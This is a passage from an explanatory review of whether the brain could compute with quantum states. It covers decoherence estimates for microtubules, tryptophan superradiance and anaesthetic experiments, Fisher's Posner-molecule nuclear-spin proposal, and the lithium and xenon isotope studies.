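The physicists Nick Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos proposed another kind of protection in the 1990s. In their model, water molecules inside the microtubule line up and interact so strongly with the tubulin wall that the tube traps energy like a cavity with mirrored sides. The superposition decays mainly as energy leaks out through the wall. This gives a lifetime of 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds, which Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025) still use in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*.

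In 2019, Xiang, Tang and Xin calculated the decoherence time of a single tubulin from its dipole moment. They included the screening layer of ions and the dielectric constant of the fluid, two of the changes Hagan and colleagues had asked for, and got only 10^-15 to 10^-13 seconds. Mavromatos and colleagues reply that the calculation leaves out ordered water, but they accept that without the cavity, coherence could not extend along a whole microtubule.

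Their longer lifetime therefore depends on the water behaving as they assume. Only the inside of the tube could act as a cavity, and the outside of the wall touches the cell's salty fluid. An earlier account of the model, *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* (2010), calls such ideas "so far mere speculations".

Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark underestimated lifetimes by treating each disturbance as independent of the last. Real surroundings have some memory, in that the forces at one moment resemble those just before. Coherence then falls slowly at first, and the lifetime becomes

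τ ≈ √(τ_T × τ_c)

where τ_T is Tegmark's lifetime and τ_c is how long the memory lasts. In water this is only 10^-14 to 10^-13 seconds, and Dewan accepts that superpositions of firing neurons remain irrelevant. Near microtubules, he thinks, the memory could last several orders of magnitude longer.

The improvement would be far too small for Orch OR. Starting from 10^-13 seconds, a memory lasting a billionth of a second would extend the lifetime to 10^-11 seconds, and reaching the 25 milliseconds Orch OR needs would take a memory of about 200 years. The correction also doesn't suit Tegmark's microtubule estimate. He treats collisions as independent, but this estimate comes from the steady force of a nearby ion, and in that calculation coherence already falls slowly at first.

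### A theory that relies on decoherence

The physicist Henry Stapp also connects consciousness with quantum mechanics, but his theory does not need long-lived superpositions. He argued that calcium ions at synapses would be in superpositions, and that small differences there could grow until the whole brain was in a superposition of many patterns of activity. Tegmark replies that this superposition would decohere as it formed.

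Stapp welcomed the calculation in a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). In his theory, decoherence separates the brain's possible states into distinct alternatives, and a person's attention can then hold one of them in place. He designed this influence of mind on brain so that decoherence would not affect it.

This protects Stapp's theory from Tegmark's numbers, but it also means that the theory offers no quantum speed-up. Stapp says the effects he relies on are not those that quantum computers use. If he is right, a brain compute estimate might leave out an influence of the mind, but not a large quantum computation.

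### How many operations fit into a lifetime

A decoherence time is of little use for estimating computing power unless the time per operation is also known. A superposition that lasts a microsecond allows a thousand steps if each takes a nanosecond, but ends before the first step is finished if each takes a millisecond.

The switching rates that Hameroff assumed for tubulin imply either 10^-7 seconds per operation, which also follows from the counts in *Modelling Microtubules in the Brain as n-qudit Quantum Hopfield Network and Beyond* (2015), or about a nanosecond, as in *Heisenberg uncertainty principle for thermal response of the microtubules*. Taking 10^-7 seconds as the time for one operation, the estimates compare as follows:

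| Estimate | Lifetime (seconds) | Operations per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Single tubulin without a cavity, reported by Mavromatos and colleagues | 10^-15 to 10^-13 | 10^-8 to 10^-6 |
| Tegmark, microtubule kink | 10^-13 | 10^-6 |
| Rosa and Faber, dipole formula with Tegmark's separation | 10^-10 | 10^-3 |
| Mavromatos and colleagues, with a cavity | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 to 10 |
| Hagan and colleagues, without gel | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 100 to 1,000 |
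| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 100,000 to 1 million |

With nanosecond switching, every entry in the last column would be 100 times larger, but the lifetime Tegmark estimated would still be far too short for even one operation.

Mavromatos and colleagues similarly compare the lifetime in their model, up to 10^-6 seconds, with the roughly 10^-8 seconds that a pulse travelling at up to 155 metres per second takes to cross a microtubule a thousandth of a millimetre long. They also point to light-absorbing proteins in algae, where one experiment found signs of coherence for 4 × 10^-13 seconds at room temperature. That may be long enough to influence the rapid movement of energy between molecules a few nanometres apart, though many researchers now attribute much of the signal to ordinary molecular vibrations. A long computation is much more demanding. Error correction can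 keep it running indefinitely, but typically only if fewer than about one operation in a hundred goes wrong, so a lifetime must cover at least 100 operations. Only Hagan and colleagues' lifetimes clearly meet this condition at both speeds.

Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, notes that estimates of how long quantum states last in microtubules span twelve orders of magnitude and argues that time is the wrong unit. Kopel instead counts how many encounters with its surroundings a system can undergo before it can no longer carry entanglement, the quantum link between separate systems. To find this number, a theory must specify what the system interacts with, how and how strongly. Converting it into seconds also requires the rate of encounters.

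In a simple model where each encounter removes a thousandth of a qubit's excitation, Kopel finds that entanglement can survive about 1,800 encounters in the least favourable surroundings and 8,000 in the most favourable. If encounters came as often as molecular collisions in water, every 10^-14 to 10^-13 seconds, even 8,000 would take less than a billionth of a second. If each encounter is ten times weaker, entanglement survives about ten times as many. In his more complicated circuit, the strength of the interaction changes the number of encounters survived about 400-fold, whereas temperature changes it by at most a factor of 1.5. For a quantum computer in the brain, isolation from the surrounding fluid would probably matter more than the brain's warmth.

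## What experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics have measured

Several laboratories have measured physical properties of microtubules, and supporters of Orch OR cite the results as evidence. To show that microtubules compute with quantum states, experiments would have to establish four things:

- Tubulin has distinct quantum states that the cell can set and read.
- Neighbouring tubulins change one another's states in a repeatable way, so that each change acts as a step of logic.
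- Superpositions of these states last long enough for many steps.
- The outcome affects when the neuron fires.

Most of the experiments so far concern how microtubules absorb and emit ultraviolet light. They mainly provide evidence about how long quantum states last, and even that evidence is indirect.

### Energy passing between tryptophans

When tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light, it loses the energy within nanoseconds as heat or as light of a longer wavelength (fluorescence). It can also pass the energy to a neighbouring molecule. Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, measured how far energy travels this way. The team included Hameroff, Penrose and the Princeton chemist Gregory Scholes.

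Researchers assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin, some of it carrying a dye that drains energy from tryptophan, and varied the amount of dye between samples. They flashed ultraviolet light at the samples and timed the fluorescence, which faded sooner with more dye. From the size of this effect, they calculated that the distance energy travels before it disappears is 6.6 nanometres in microtubules, a little less than the length of one tubulin, and 4 nanometres in unassembled tubulin.

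Their simulation of ordinary energy transfer gave only 1.5 nanometres. It used Förster theory, in which energy jumps at random from one molecule to the next without superposition across many molecules. Kalra and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fourfold gap that are simpler than a quantum one. The simulation treated each molecule as a point, which is inaccurate at such short distances, and overlapping electron clouds could speed up the jumps. The figure of 6.6 nanometres also comes from a formula for diffusion, which is a random walk, so it can't itself be evidence of coherent movement.

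A random walk is a poor way to send a signal, because going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. The energy would therefore have to last more than 20,000 times longer to spread over a thousandth of a millimetre. Kalra and colleagues think it unlikely that living things use the effect.

Orch OR's supporters are more interested in the team's results with anaesthetics. Etomidate reduced the distance to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane to 5.8. Picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also weakened the transfer of energy to the dye, so the effect is not specific to drugs that cause unconsciousness. Kalra and colleagues attribute the anaesthetics' effect to a change in how the protein screens electric forces.

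The review *Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a stricter test of whether anaesthetics work by damping quantum effects in microtubules. If they do, the damping should increase with the dose, and stronger anaesthetics should cause more of it. Kalra and colleagues tested each drug at a single concentration, 50 micromolar. Etomidate causes unconsciousness at a far lower concentration than isoflurane, but the two had nearly the same effect at that concentration.

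### Superradiance

Kurian's operation counts draw on his group's work on superradiance, in which many tryptophans that share an excitation emit light faster together because their waves can reinforce one another. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans could emit light thousands of times faster, before allowing for disorder.

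The experiment did not time the emission. It measured the quantum yield, which is the fraction of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits. If light escapes faster, less energy has time to turn into heat, so superradiance should raise the yield. The team found these yields for tryptophan:

| Sample | Yield with 280-nanometre light | Yield with 295-nanometre light |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan in solution | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
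| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

The yield rises from tubulin to microtubules, as the theory predicts. At 280 nanometres, however, other amino acids absorb about half the light, so the result depends on an estimate of their share. At 295 nanometres tryptophan does nearly all the absorbing, and there the rise is less than twice its combined uncertainty. Microtubules also scatter light, which makes it harder to measure how much they absorb. Their yield at 280 nanometres ranges from 15.7% to 19.5%, depending on the correction for scattering.

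The yield would also rise if tryptophans in microtubules lost less energy as heat. Babcock and colleagues consider this unlikely, because tryptophan's yield falls when it is part of tubulin, which suggests that the protein adds losses. But they note that tryptophan's yield in various proteins ranges from about a tenth to nearly three times its value in water. Assembly into a microtubule changes the tryptophans' surroundings, and a change in yield of this size does not require a collective effect.

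Babcock and colleagues accept that they need to measure how quickly the light is emitted, but warn that tryptophan's irregular decay makes the rate hard to determine reliably. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Room-temperature superradiance from quantum optical networks in protein fibers*, mentions newer measurements on the femtosecond scale (10^-15 seconds), which is short enough to follow the brightest states.

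Disorder greatly reduces the predicted speed-up in emission. In a model of a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps cells divide, the fastest emission is about 3,600 times quicker than that of a single tryptophan. Varying the tryptophans' energies by about as much as the thermal energy at room temperature lowered the speed-up to about 20 times. The predicted yield hardly changed despite this, because states of similar energy took over much of the emission.

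Superradiance would be an odd basis for a computer because it makes the shared state disappear sooner. The same theory also predicts subradiant states, in which the waves cancel and the light takes up to tens of seconds to escape. But energy can leave as heat too, and at the rate Babcock and colleagues use for such losses, an excitation would last about 0.3 nanoseconds even if it emitted no light.

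The effect may not be special to microtubules either. *Quantum-enhanced photoprotection in neuroprotein architectures emerges from collective light-matter interactions* (2024) predicts it in actin bundles and in amyloid fibrils, the protein fibres that accumulate in Alzheimer's disease. The paper suggests that the effect protects cells by converting harmful ultraviolet light into lower-energy light, which would be a use for a quantum effect in the brain that involves no computation.

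### Slow light and simulated entanglement

Jack Tuszyński and colleagues, including Hameroff, studied delayed luminescence, in which tubulin and microtubules trap light and re-emit it long after ordinary fluorescence has ended. Anaesthetics shortened the delay. Tuszyński suspects a quantum origin, possibly superradiance, but does not claim to know what the effect means for the brain.

Superradiance makes light escape sooner, so it does not readily explain a delay. A more ordinary candidate is a triplet state, in which the spins of a molecule's electrons prevent it from releasing energy quickly. Tryptophan inside a rigid protein can glow from such a state for seconds, and small molecules that enter the protein can shorten the glow. Storing energy is also different from preserving a superposition. For example, a glow-in-the-dark toy stores energy for hours without keeping anything in superposition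 for that long.

Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated how long quantum links might last between the eight tryptophans of one tubulin, comparing several ways of sharing a single excitation among them. When the excitation started in the brightest state, most of the coherence vanished within about a nanosecond, and entanglement appeared only briefly. When it started in the darkest state, both persisted throughout the 80 nanoseconds simulated. In larger networks, disorder suppressed long-distance transport.

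The simulation's figure of 80 nanoseconds is shorter than the 100 nanoseconds that Hameroff and Penrose allow for one tubulin switch, and about 300,000 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds of a conscious moment in Orch OR. The figure is also optimistic, because the simulated tryptophans lose energy only as light, while real ones also lose it as heat. "Information flow" in this model means that correlations spread between molecules, whether or not anything in the neuron uses them. The model does not assume that ultraviolet excitations perform the neuron's computation.

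### Conditions inside a cell

These experiments used ultraviolet lamps, but the inside of the skull is dark except for a little light that cells emit, mostly as a by-product of reactions with oxygen. Babcock and colleagues point to reports that this light includes ultraviolet, and suggest that tryptophan networks could carry signals during oxidative stress. But the evidence for ultraviolet emission comes largely from single-celled organisms such as bacteria and yeast, and studies of the human body have not found it.

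Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock suggest that oxidative chemistry could also excite tryptophans directly, without a light source. But to write a bit this way, the cell would have to excite a particular tryptophan at a particular time, and it can't control either if the reaction happens by chance.

Purified samples also lack most of what surrounds a microtubule in a cell, including ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Ferritin binds to microtubules and absorbs ultraviolet light, and its empty shell dims the fluorescence of tubulin. Chris Rourk argued in 2026 that ferritin would suppress superradiance and energy transfer in living cells. He has a competing hypothesis, proposed in *Electron tunneling associated with ferritin in vivo in the retina, the cochlea* (2023), that several tissues use electrons tunnelling through ferritin. But his objection is easy to test by adding realistic amounts of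 ferritin to the samples and repeating the measurements.

### Magnetic isotopes

Another experiment avoids the problem of light. Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry, but their nuclei can differ in magnetism. The May 2026 review *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (Gassab, Adams and colleagues) cites a recent report that substituting a magnetic isotope changed how tubulin assembles into microtubules in the laboratory.

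One possible explanation is a radical pair, two molecules or parts of a molecule that each have an unpaired electron. The electrons' spins affect which reactions can occur, and nearby magnetic nuclei affect the spins. But isotopes also differ in mass, which can change reaction rates even if spin plays no role. A good experiment therefore needs non-magnetic isotopes both lighter and heavier than the magnetic one. Impurities could also differ between isotope samples. The reviewers call for independent replication and a more detailed mechanism.

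A confirmed result would show that spin affects microtubule growth, but not that the spins store data or interact as logic gates. Radical pairs may also help birds sense magnetic fields, and this is not usually taken as evidence of quantum computing in birds.

### The argument from anaesthesia

Anaesthesia, Hameroff's field, has always been central to his case. The potency of many anaesthetics rises with their solubility in oil (the Meyer-Overton correlation), which suggests that chemically different drugs act in similar oily places. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* argues that decades of work on membrane proteins have not produced a unified explanation, and that the oily pockets of tubulin are a promising alternative.

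The correlation is not specific to tubulin, because many proteins have oily pockets. In one experiment, halothane, an older anaesthetic gas, bound to tubulin and to about three dozen other proteins. Supporters also rely on computer models of tubulin. In one model, eight anaesthetics abolished a vibration at 613 terahertz, while two similar molecules that do not cause anaesthesia left it intact. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* says that no other candidate target reproduces the drugs' potencies in this way. But nobody has shown that the modelled vibration affects neurons. In Kalra and colleagues' own modelling, etomidate and isoflurane bound only weakly to moderately, across 16 sites on tubulin with no clear preference.

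Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested the idea in eight rats. Epothilone B is a cancer drug that binds to microtubules and keeps them from coming apart. The team exposed the rats to 4% isoflurane and recorded how long each took to lose its righting reflex, meaning that it no longer turned over within 30 seconds of being placed on its back. After receiving epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight were slower. The researchers doing the timing did not know when the rats had received the drug.

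The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the delay could reflect growing tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats never received the drug, and they also became 69 seconds slower over about 70 days of repeated sessions. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay in the main experiment. But when the four undrugged rats resumed sessions after a break, they slowed by 4.5 seconds per day, which would add 72 seconds over the 16 days used in that estimate, more than the entire effect. A comparison group receiving dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

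The size of the effect is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 37 to 109 seconds, or 13 to 43 seconds if eight outlying sessions are excluded. Later work suggests the effect is real. *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that another study broadly replicated and extended the result with different microtubule drugs, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory as the rat study, cites a confirmation in mice.

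Studies of other species suggest a similar effect. In tadpoles, drugs that stabilise microtubules altered the effect of an anthracene-based anaesthetic. Breast cancer patients who had been given taxanes, which also stabilise microtubules, needed more opioid painkillers during surgery than other patients and had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision. But their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly from those of other patients. Taxanes also penetrate the brain poorly, and they often damage nerves elsewhere in the body, which could affect pain without involving consciousness.

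### What else could explain the delay

Even if microtubule drugs reliably delay anaesthesia, the cause may not be quantum. By altering microtubules, the drugs could disrupt transport to the synapses and so change how synapses respond to anaesthetics. The drugs might also make a rat feel ill, so that it breathes less deeply and takes up the gas more slowly. Measuring the steady concentration that keeps an animal unconscious would help to rule out slower uptake as the explanation.

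Anaesthetics also affect microtubules through ordinary chemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes experiments in which sevoflurane caused cells to attach more phosphate groups to the microtubule-binding protein tau. In one mouse study, the change was present an hour after anaesthesia and gone the next day.

The evidence for membrane targets is stronger. Isoflurane and etomidate both strengthen the GABA-A receptor, a channel through which neurons inhibit one another. Mice with a single altered amino acid in one part of this receptor are largely resistant to etomidate, although their microtubules are normal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that etomidate causes unconsciousness mainly by damping energy transfer in tubulin. Isoflurane has several other targets, including mitochondria, a protein that helps release signals at synapses,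 and neurons that promote sleep. Different anaesthetics may work in different ways, so the lack of a shared target isn't evidence for microtubules.

Khan and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with conventional theories, but consider it better support for Orch OR, which specifically predicts that microtubules matter. They add that other proteins can account for isoflurane's effect on synapses, so its binding to microtubules may act on consciousness directly. But if other proteins can account for that effect, less remains to be explained by microtubules. The prediction that microtubules matter also doesn't depend on the quantum part of the theory, since it would be the same if microtubules were purely classical computers.

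The most direct claim about firing comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group. Khan and colleagues say that the group detected megahertz and gigahertz oscillations from microtubules in cultured neurons, and that these tracked firing better than membrane voltage did. Electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies also changed the voltage between neighbouring neurons. But firing could cause the oscillations, and oscillations can be entirely classical. Waves that reach microtubules also reach the membrane and everything else in the cell.

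### How the 2026 review grades the evidence

In their review, Gassab and colleagues compare quantum claims across biology. They consider hydrogen tunnelling in some enzyme reactions well supported, and magnetic sensing through radical pairs plausible but unresolved. They describe the evidence on microtubules as "nonconvergent" and treat microtubules as an unresolved candidate for unusual optical effects, without an established function. They place broad claims about microtubules' role in the body in their most speculative group, and call the idea that microtubules support quantum computation on the scale of cognition speculative and controversial.

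These reviewers are not hostile to the field, and one of them, Travis Craddock, worked on both the energy-transfer experiment and the 2026 simulation. The reviewers' assessment is much more cautious than that of Khan and colleagues, who write that experiments have verified quantum coherence in warm microtubules and cite the superradiance study among their evidence. That study inferred a collective effect from quantum yields and did not measure how long coherence lasts.

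The reviewers want independent laboratories to repeat the measurements on standard samples and look for signs that distinguish coherent sharing from random hopping. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, published in October 2026, proposes two tests that could count against superradiance or its link to anaesthesia. The first repeats the quantum yield measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon at clinical doses. If neither the yield nor the timing of the light changes, anaesthetics do not work by disrupting superradiance. The second replaces particular tryptophans in tubulin with other amino acids. If the yield stays the same, those tryptophans are not responsible for the effect.

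Khan and colleagues suggest looking for a microtubule vibration in the brains of living animals that weakens or shifts under anaesthesia. That would bring the evidence closer to normal conditions, but anaesthesia changes so much else that the change in vibration could be a consequence of unconsciousness rather than its cause. An experiment to test whether microtubules compute would have to alter the proposed quantum states while leaving the microtubules' structure and transport intact, and then check whether the neurons fire differently.

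## Nuclear spins as longer-lived quantum memory

The strongest answer yet to Tegmark's objection is that the brain might store quantum information in the spins of atomic nuclei, which can change without moving any charge. In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) described in detail how phosphorus nuclei might do this.

### Why phosphorus

Magnetic fields disturb any nucleus that has spin. If its spin is greater than 1/2, electric fields usually disturb it too, and in salty water these fields are strong and constantly changing. Fisher puts the decoherence time of dissolved lithium-7, which has spin 3/2, at about 10 seconds. Lithium-6 barely responds to electric fields, and its coherence can last 5 minutes.

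Among the common elements in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have nuclei with spin 1/2. Fisher chose phosphorus, which cells move around as phosphate, a phosphorus atom bonded to four oxygens. In water, a hydrogen ion usually attaches to the phosphate, and the hydrogen's spin limits the phosphorus's decoherence time to about 1 second. That is long enough for phosphate to drift across a cell, which takes about a hundredth of a second, but too short for a lasting memory.

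For longer storage, Fisher proposes the Posner molecule, a cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates about a nanometre wide. Calcium takes the place of the hydrogen, and nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin. Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water still produce magnetic fields, which would turn the phosphorus spins at a frequency *f*_dip of about 10^3 per second and scramble them within a millisecond. But the cluster tumbles at a frequency *f*_rot of about 10^11 per second, so the disturbances almost cancel out:

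τ ≈ *f*_rot / *f*_dip² ≈ 10^11 / 10^6 = 10^5 seconds

This is about a day.

### From an enzyme to a spike

At body temperature nuclear spins point in almost completely random directions, so something has to put them into a useful quantum state first. Fisher proposes that pyrophosphatase, an enzyme that splits pyrophosphate (two joined phosphates) into separate ones, does this. The two phosphorus spins in pyrophosphate can form a singlet, an entangled state in which they always point in opposite directions, or one of three triplet states.

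In Fisher's model, the enzyme can split the molecule only after the molecule has turned inside the enzyme's pocket. Because the two phosphorus nuclei are identical, quantum mechanics ties their spin state to how the molecule rotates. In a triplet, the clockwise and anticlockwise routes cancel out, so the molecule cannot complete the turn. The enzyme therefore splits only singlets, releasing two phosphates with entangled spins. The cancellation is complete only if both directions are equally easy, which Fisher assumes. Gassab and colleagues cite more realistic models in which this reaction produces entanglement inefficiently.

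If the two phosphates join different Posner molecules, those molecules become entangled too. Neurons then have to take them up. A neuron releases the signalling chemical glutamate from small sacs called vesicles, then pulls the vesicles back in along with some of the surrounding fluid. Fisher suggests that Posner molecules enter with this fluid, dissolve as the vesicle turns acidic, and form again inside the neuron after a transport protein moves their phosphate out of the vesicle. Between dissolving and forming again, the phosphates are free, and he estimates that their spins then keep their quantum state for only about a second.

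Two of Fisher's Posner molecules inside a neuron can then bind. Each molecule looks the same after a third of a turn, and this symmetry divides its spin states into three classes, labelled 0, 1 and −1. Two molecules bind only if their labels add up to zero, so binding measures the spins. The bound pair stops rotating, dissolves more easily and releases 18 calcium ions, which promote more glutamate release. If these molecules are entangled with others in a second neuron, their binding changes the odds that those others bind, and the two neurons' firing tends to be correlated.

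One pair of clusters would have little effect. In a synaptic ending of 0.1 cubic micrometres, the pair's 18 calcium ions would raise the calcium concentration by about 0.3 micromolar, before proteins bind most of them. Triggering glutamate release usually takes 10 micromolar or more close to the vesicles, so many pairs would have to dissolve at nearly the same time. Fisher does envisage clouds of entangled clusters.

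### How long the entanglement would last

*Posner molecules* (Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle, 2017) calculated the cluster's structure in more detail, and Fisher's estimate rose to 21 days. Later estimates are much shorter. *Posner qubits* (Player and Hore, 2018) derived an upper limit of 37 minutes, and *The Biological Qubit* (Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues, 2022) found that entanglement usually disappears within a second.

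| Source | Where the phosphorus is | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Free phosphate | about 1 second |
| Fisher | Posner molecule | 10^5 seconds (about a day) |
| Swift and colleagues | Posner molecule | 1.8 × 10^6 seconds (21 days) |
| Player and Hore | Posner molecule | at most 37 minutes, probably a few seconds |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Posner molecule | under 1 second in 95% of structures |
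| Agarwal and colleagues | Smaller cluster with four phosphates | 100 to 1,000 seconds |

Player and Hore point out that the six phosphorus nuclei disturb one another much more than hydrogen in the surrounding water does, which Fisher had assumed would be the main disturbance. Their figure of 37 minutes applies to a rigid cluster tumbling freely in pure water. Inside a cell, the cluster might stick to a protein and tumble more slowly, encounter dissolved oxygen, which is magnetic, or swap an entangled phosphate for an ordinary one. Even with no outside disturbance, the original pair's entanglement spreads to the other spins within a second and returns only occasionally.

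Agarwal and colleagues simulated 102 possible structures of the Posner molecule. In one, entanglement briefly reappeared as late as 119 seconds, but only a computation that happened to use the spins at that moment could benefit. They also calculated that a Posner molecule would take about 14 hours to drift one centimetre along an axon. In one second it would drift about 45 micrometres through water, enough to cross a cell body but not to link distant parts of the brain.

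The smaller cluster does better because it has fewer nuclei to share the entanglement. The spins in a pair of these clusters evolve at up to about 7,400 different frequencies, compared with up to two million for a pair of Posner molecules, so the smaller clusters' spins fall out of step more slowly. But no experiment appears to have observed the smaller cluster, and five of the six shapes modelled lack the threefold symmetry that Fisher's binding rule uses.

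The Posner molecule may also lack the symmetry needed for readout. Agarwal, Aiello and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamical Ensemble of the Posner Molecule is not Symmetric*, found that it keeps changing shape and is mostly asymmetric. This is a more serious problem than the shorter lifetime, because a memory is useless if nothing can read it. Even one second is long enough for many spikes and is ten trillion times Tegmark's figure for microtubules.

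Measurements on other molecules make lifetimes of days look unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which phosphorus singlets in other compounds lasted from under half a second to a few tens of seconds. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) mentions recent work that found lifetimes of only milliseconds for the two phosphorus spins in ADP, a relative of ATP.

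### What the clusters could compute

Yunger Halpern and Crosson (2017), in *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition*, assumed that Fisher's chemistry is right and asked what it would allow. It would allow only a limited set of operations: the enzyme prepares singlets, phosphates group into clusters, spins rotate slightly, binding tests whether two clusters' labels add up to zero, and clusters dissolve, freeing their phosphates to form new ones.

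They found that a cluster could store one three-level unit of quantum information in a code that detects any error in a single spin. The operations could also prepare a large entangled state that would support any quantum computation, provided something could measure the spins one at a time in ways that depend on earlier results. It is not known whether the clusters' own operations can make such measurements. In one example, entanglement between two clusters raised the probability that they bind from 33.6% to 100%. But Fisher's proposal requires binding in one neuron to affect binding in another, which the example does not cover.

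Yunger Halpern and Crosson sometimes assume complete control over every molecule, which they say is impractical. In a neuron, clusters meet by chance, and Fisher's proposal includes no mechanism for making the right ones meet in the right order. Kopel observes that Fisher specifies how long the spins store information but not how they process it or how fast, so the proposal gives no count of operations per second. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the mechanism might alter reaction rates in an otherwise classical brain but would hardly amount to quantum computing. That is a fair reading of the current proposal, which describes correlated calcium release but no algorithm that uses it.

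### Which steps anyone has observed

The ordinary chemistry at the two ends of the chain is well established, but the quantum steps in between are not.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The enzyme splits pyrophosphate | Established |
| The released phosphates have entangled spins | Not observed |
| Posner molecules form | Clusters of about the right size seen in artificial body fluids; none confirmed in the brain |
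| The clusters preserve entanglement | Calculated, not measured |
| Neurons take up phosphate through vesicles | The transport protein carried phosphate in frog egg cells; the vesicle route is unconfirmed |
| Spin states decide which clusters bind | Not observed directly |
| Calcium triggers glutamate release | Established, but not with calcium from Posner molecules |
| Entanglement correlates the firing of separate neurons | Not observed |

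Even the form of the clusters is uncertain. Chemists studying how calcium phosphate solidifies have also proposed a smaller charged cluster with three phosphates, and one team found branched, chain-like assemblies at the earliest stage. Pötzl, Turhan and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperpolarized NMR Combined with Quantum Mechanical Simulations Reveal Atomistic Structures*, combined magnetic resonance with simulations because structural details are hard to resolve with the usual measurements.

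Fisher proposed a direct test in 2015. Researchers would use the enzyme to make entangled clusters, divide the solution between two containers, add acid and look for matching bursts of calcium. In late 2025, Adams and Petruccione still described long-lived spin coherence and useful entanglement in this system as unverified. They also considered the readout step unconvincing and suggested that the nuclei might pass their information to electrons, whose spins are known to affect chemical reactions.

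### Lithium isotopes

Most of the experimental work has instead compared isotopes. Fisher proposed that two lithium ions could replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule and disturb its phosphorus spins, which might explain why lithium calms mania. If so, lithium-6 and lithium-7 should have different effects. He cited a 1986 study in which mother rats were unusually alert when fed lithium-6 and unusually sluggish when fed lithium-7.

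Aaron Ettenberg and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2020. They fed rats lithium-6, lithium-7, natural lithium or ordinary salt for 30 days, then injected ketamine to make them hyperactive. *Entangled radicals may explain lithium effects on hyperactivity* reports that each isotope group had 16 rats. Over the next hour, the lithium-6 group travelled 201 metres on average and the lithium-7 group 256 metres. The difference is about four times its estimated standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

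If lithium works by disturbing phosphorus spins, as Fisher proposes, the more strongly magnetic lithium-7 might be expected to calm the rats more than lithium-6, but it calmed them less. Lithium-7 is also 17% heavier, an unusually large difference between isotopes. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, a review (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025), cites an older finding that the cerebral cortex of rats accumulates about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7. Ettenberg's rats had similar lithium levels in their blood, but that does not show their brains received equal doses.

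In *Evidence for a possible quantum effect*, Straub, Patel and colleagues (2025), including Fisher, tested lithium isotopes in solution rather than in animals. They mixed calcium and phosphate with one of two lithium isotopes at body temperature and measured how much light the growing particles scattered over five minutes. At pH 7.4 the isotopes gave the same result. At pH 8.1 the particles were the same size with both isotopes, but the lithium-7 solution scattered more light, which suggests that it contained more large particles. Each light-scattering curve is an average of five trials.

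This is the most relevant result so far, because Fisher's theory predicts that lithium isotopes could affect how clusters aggregate. But the experiment did not measure entanglement, and the effect appeared only in a narrow range of acidity. The lithium concentration was 250 millimolar, at least 250 times the usual level in a patient's blood. Straub and colleagues argue against an effect of mass because the two isotopes diffuse through water at indistinguishable rates, but Delacour and colleagues cite a study that measured a difference. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* also reports a tiny shift in the phosphorus signal, consistent with lithium-6 forming slightly longer bonds because it is lighter.

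Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, also store calcium as calcium phosphate. In mitochondria from mouse brains, lithium increased the storage capacity, and lithium-7 did so more than lithium-6. But the two isotopes had equal effects on a sodium channel, a mitochondrial calcium transporter, and two enzymes often proposed as lithium's targets. Delacour and colleagues, some of whom worked on the mitochondrial experiments, conclude that nobody has yet shown that the difference in calcium storage changes how neurons signal.

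### Xenon isotopes

Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that hardly reacts chemically, so differences between its isotopes are harder to attribute to chemistry. In 2018, Na Li and colleagues divided 80 mice into four groups and measured the concentration of each isotope at which half the mice lost their righting reflex. They added 0.5% isoflurane because xenon is a weak anaesthetic. The isotopes without nuclear spin required concentrations of 15% (xenon-132) and 16% (xenon-134), while those with nuclear spin required 22% (xenon-131) and 23% (xenon-129).

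The team calculated that xenon alone would require concentrations of about 70% and 72% for the isotopes without spin, and 99% and 105% for those with it. These figures are less reliable than the measured ones because isoflurane supplied nearly four-fifths of the anaesthetic effect, and the calculation multiplies the measured xenon doses by more than four.

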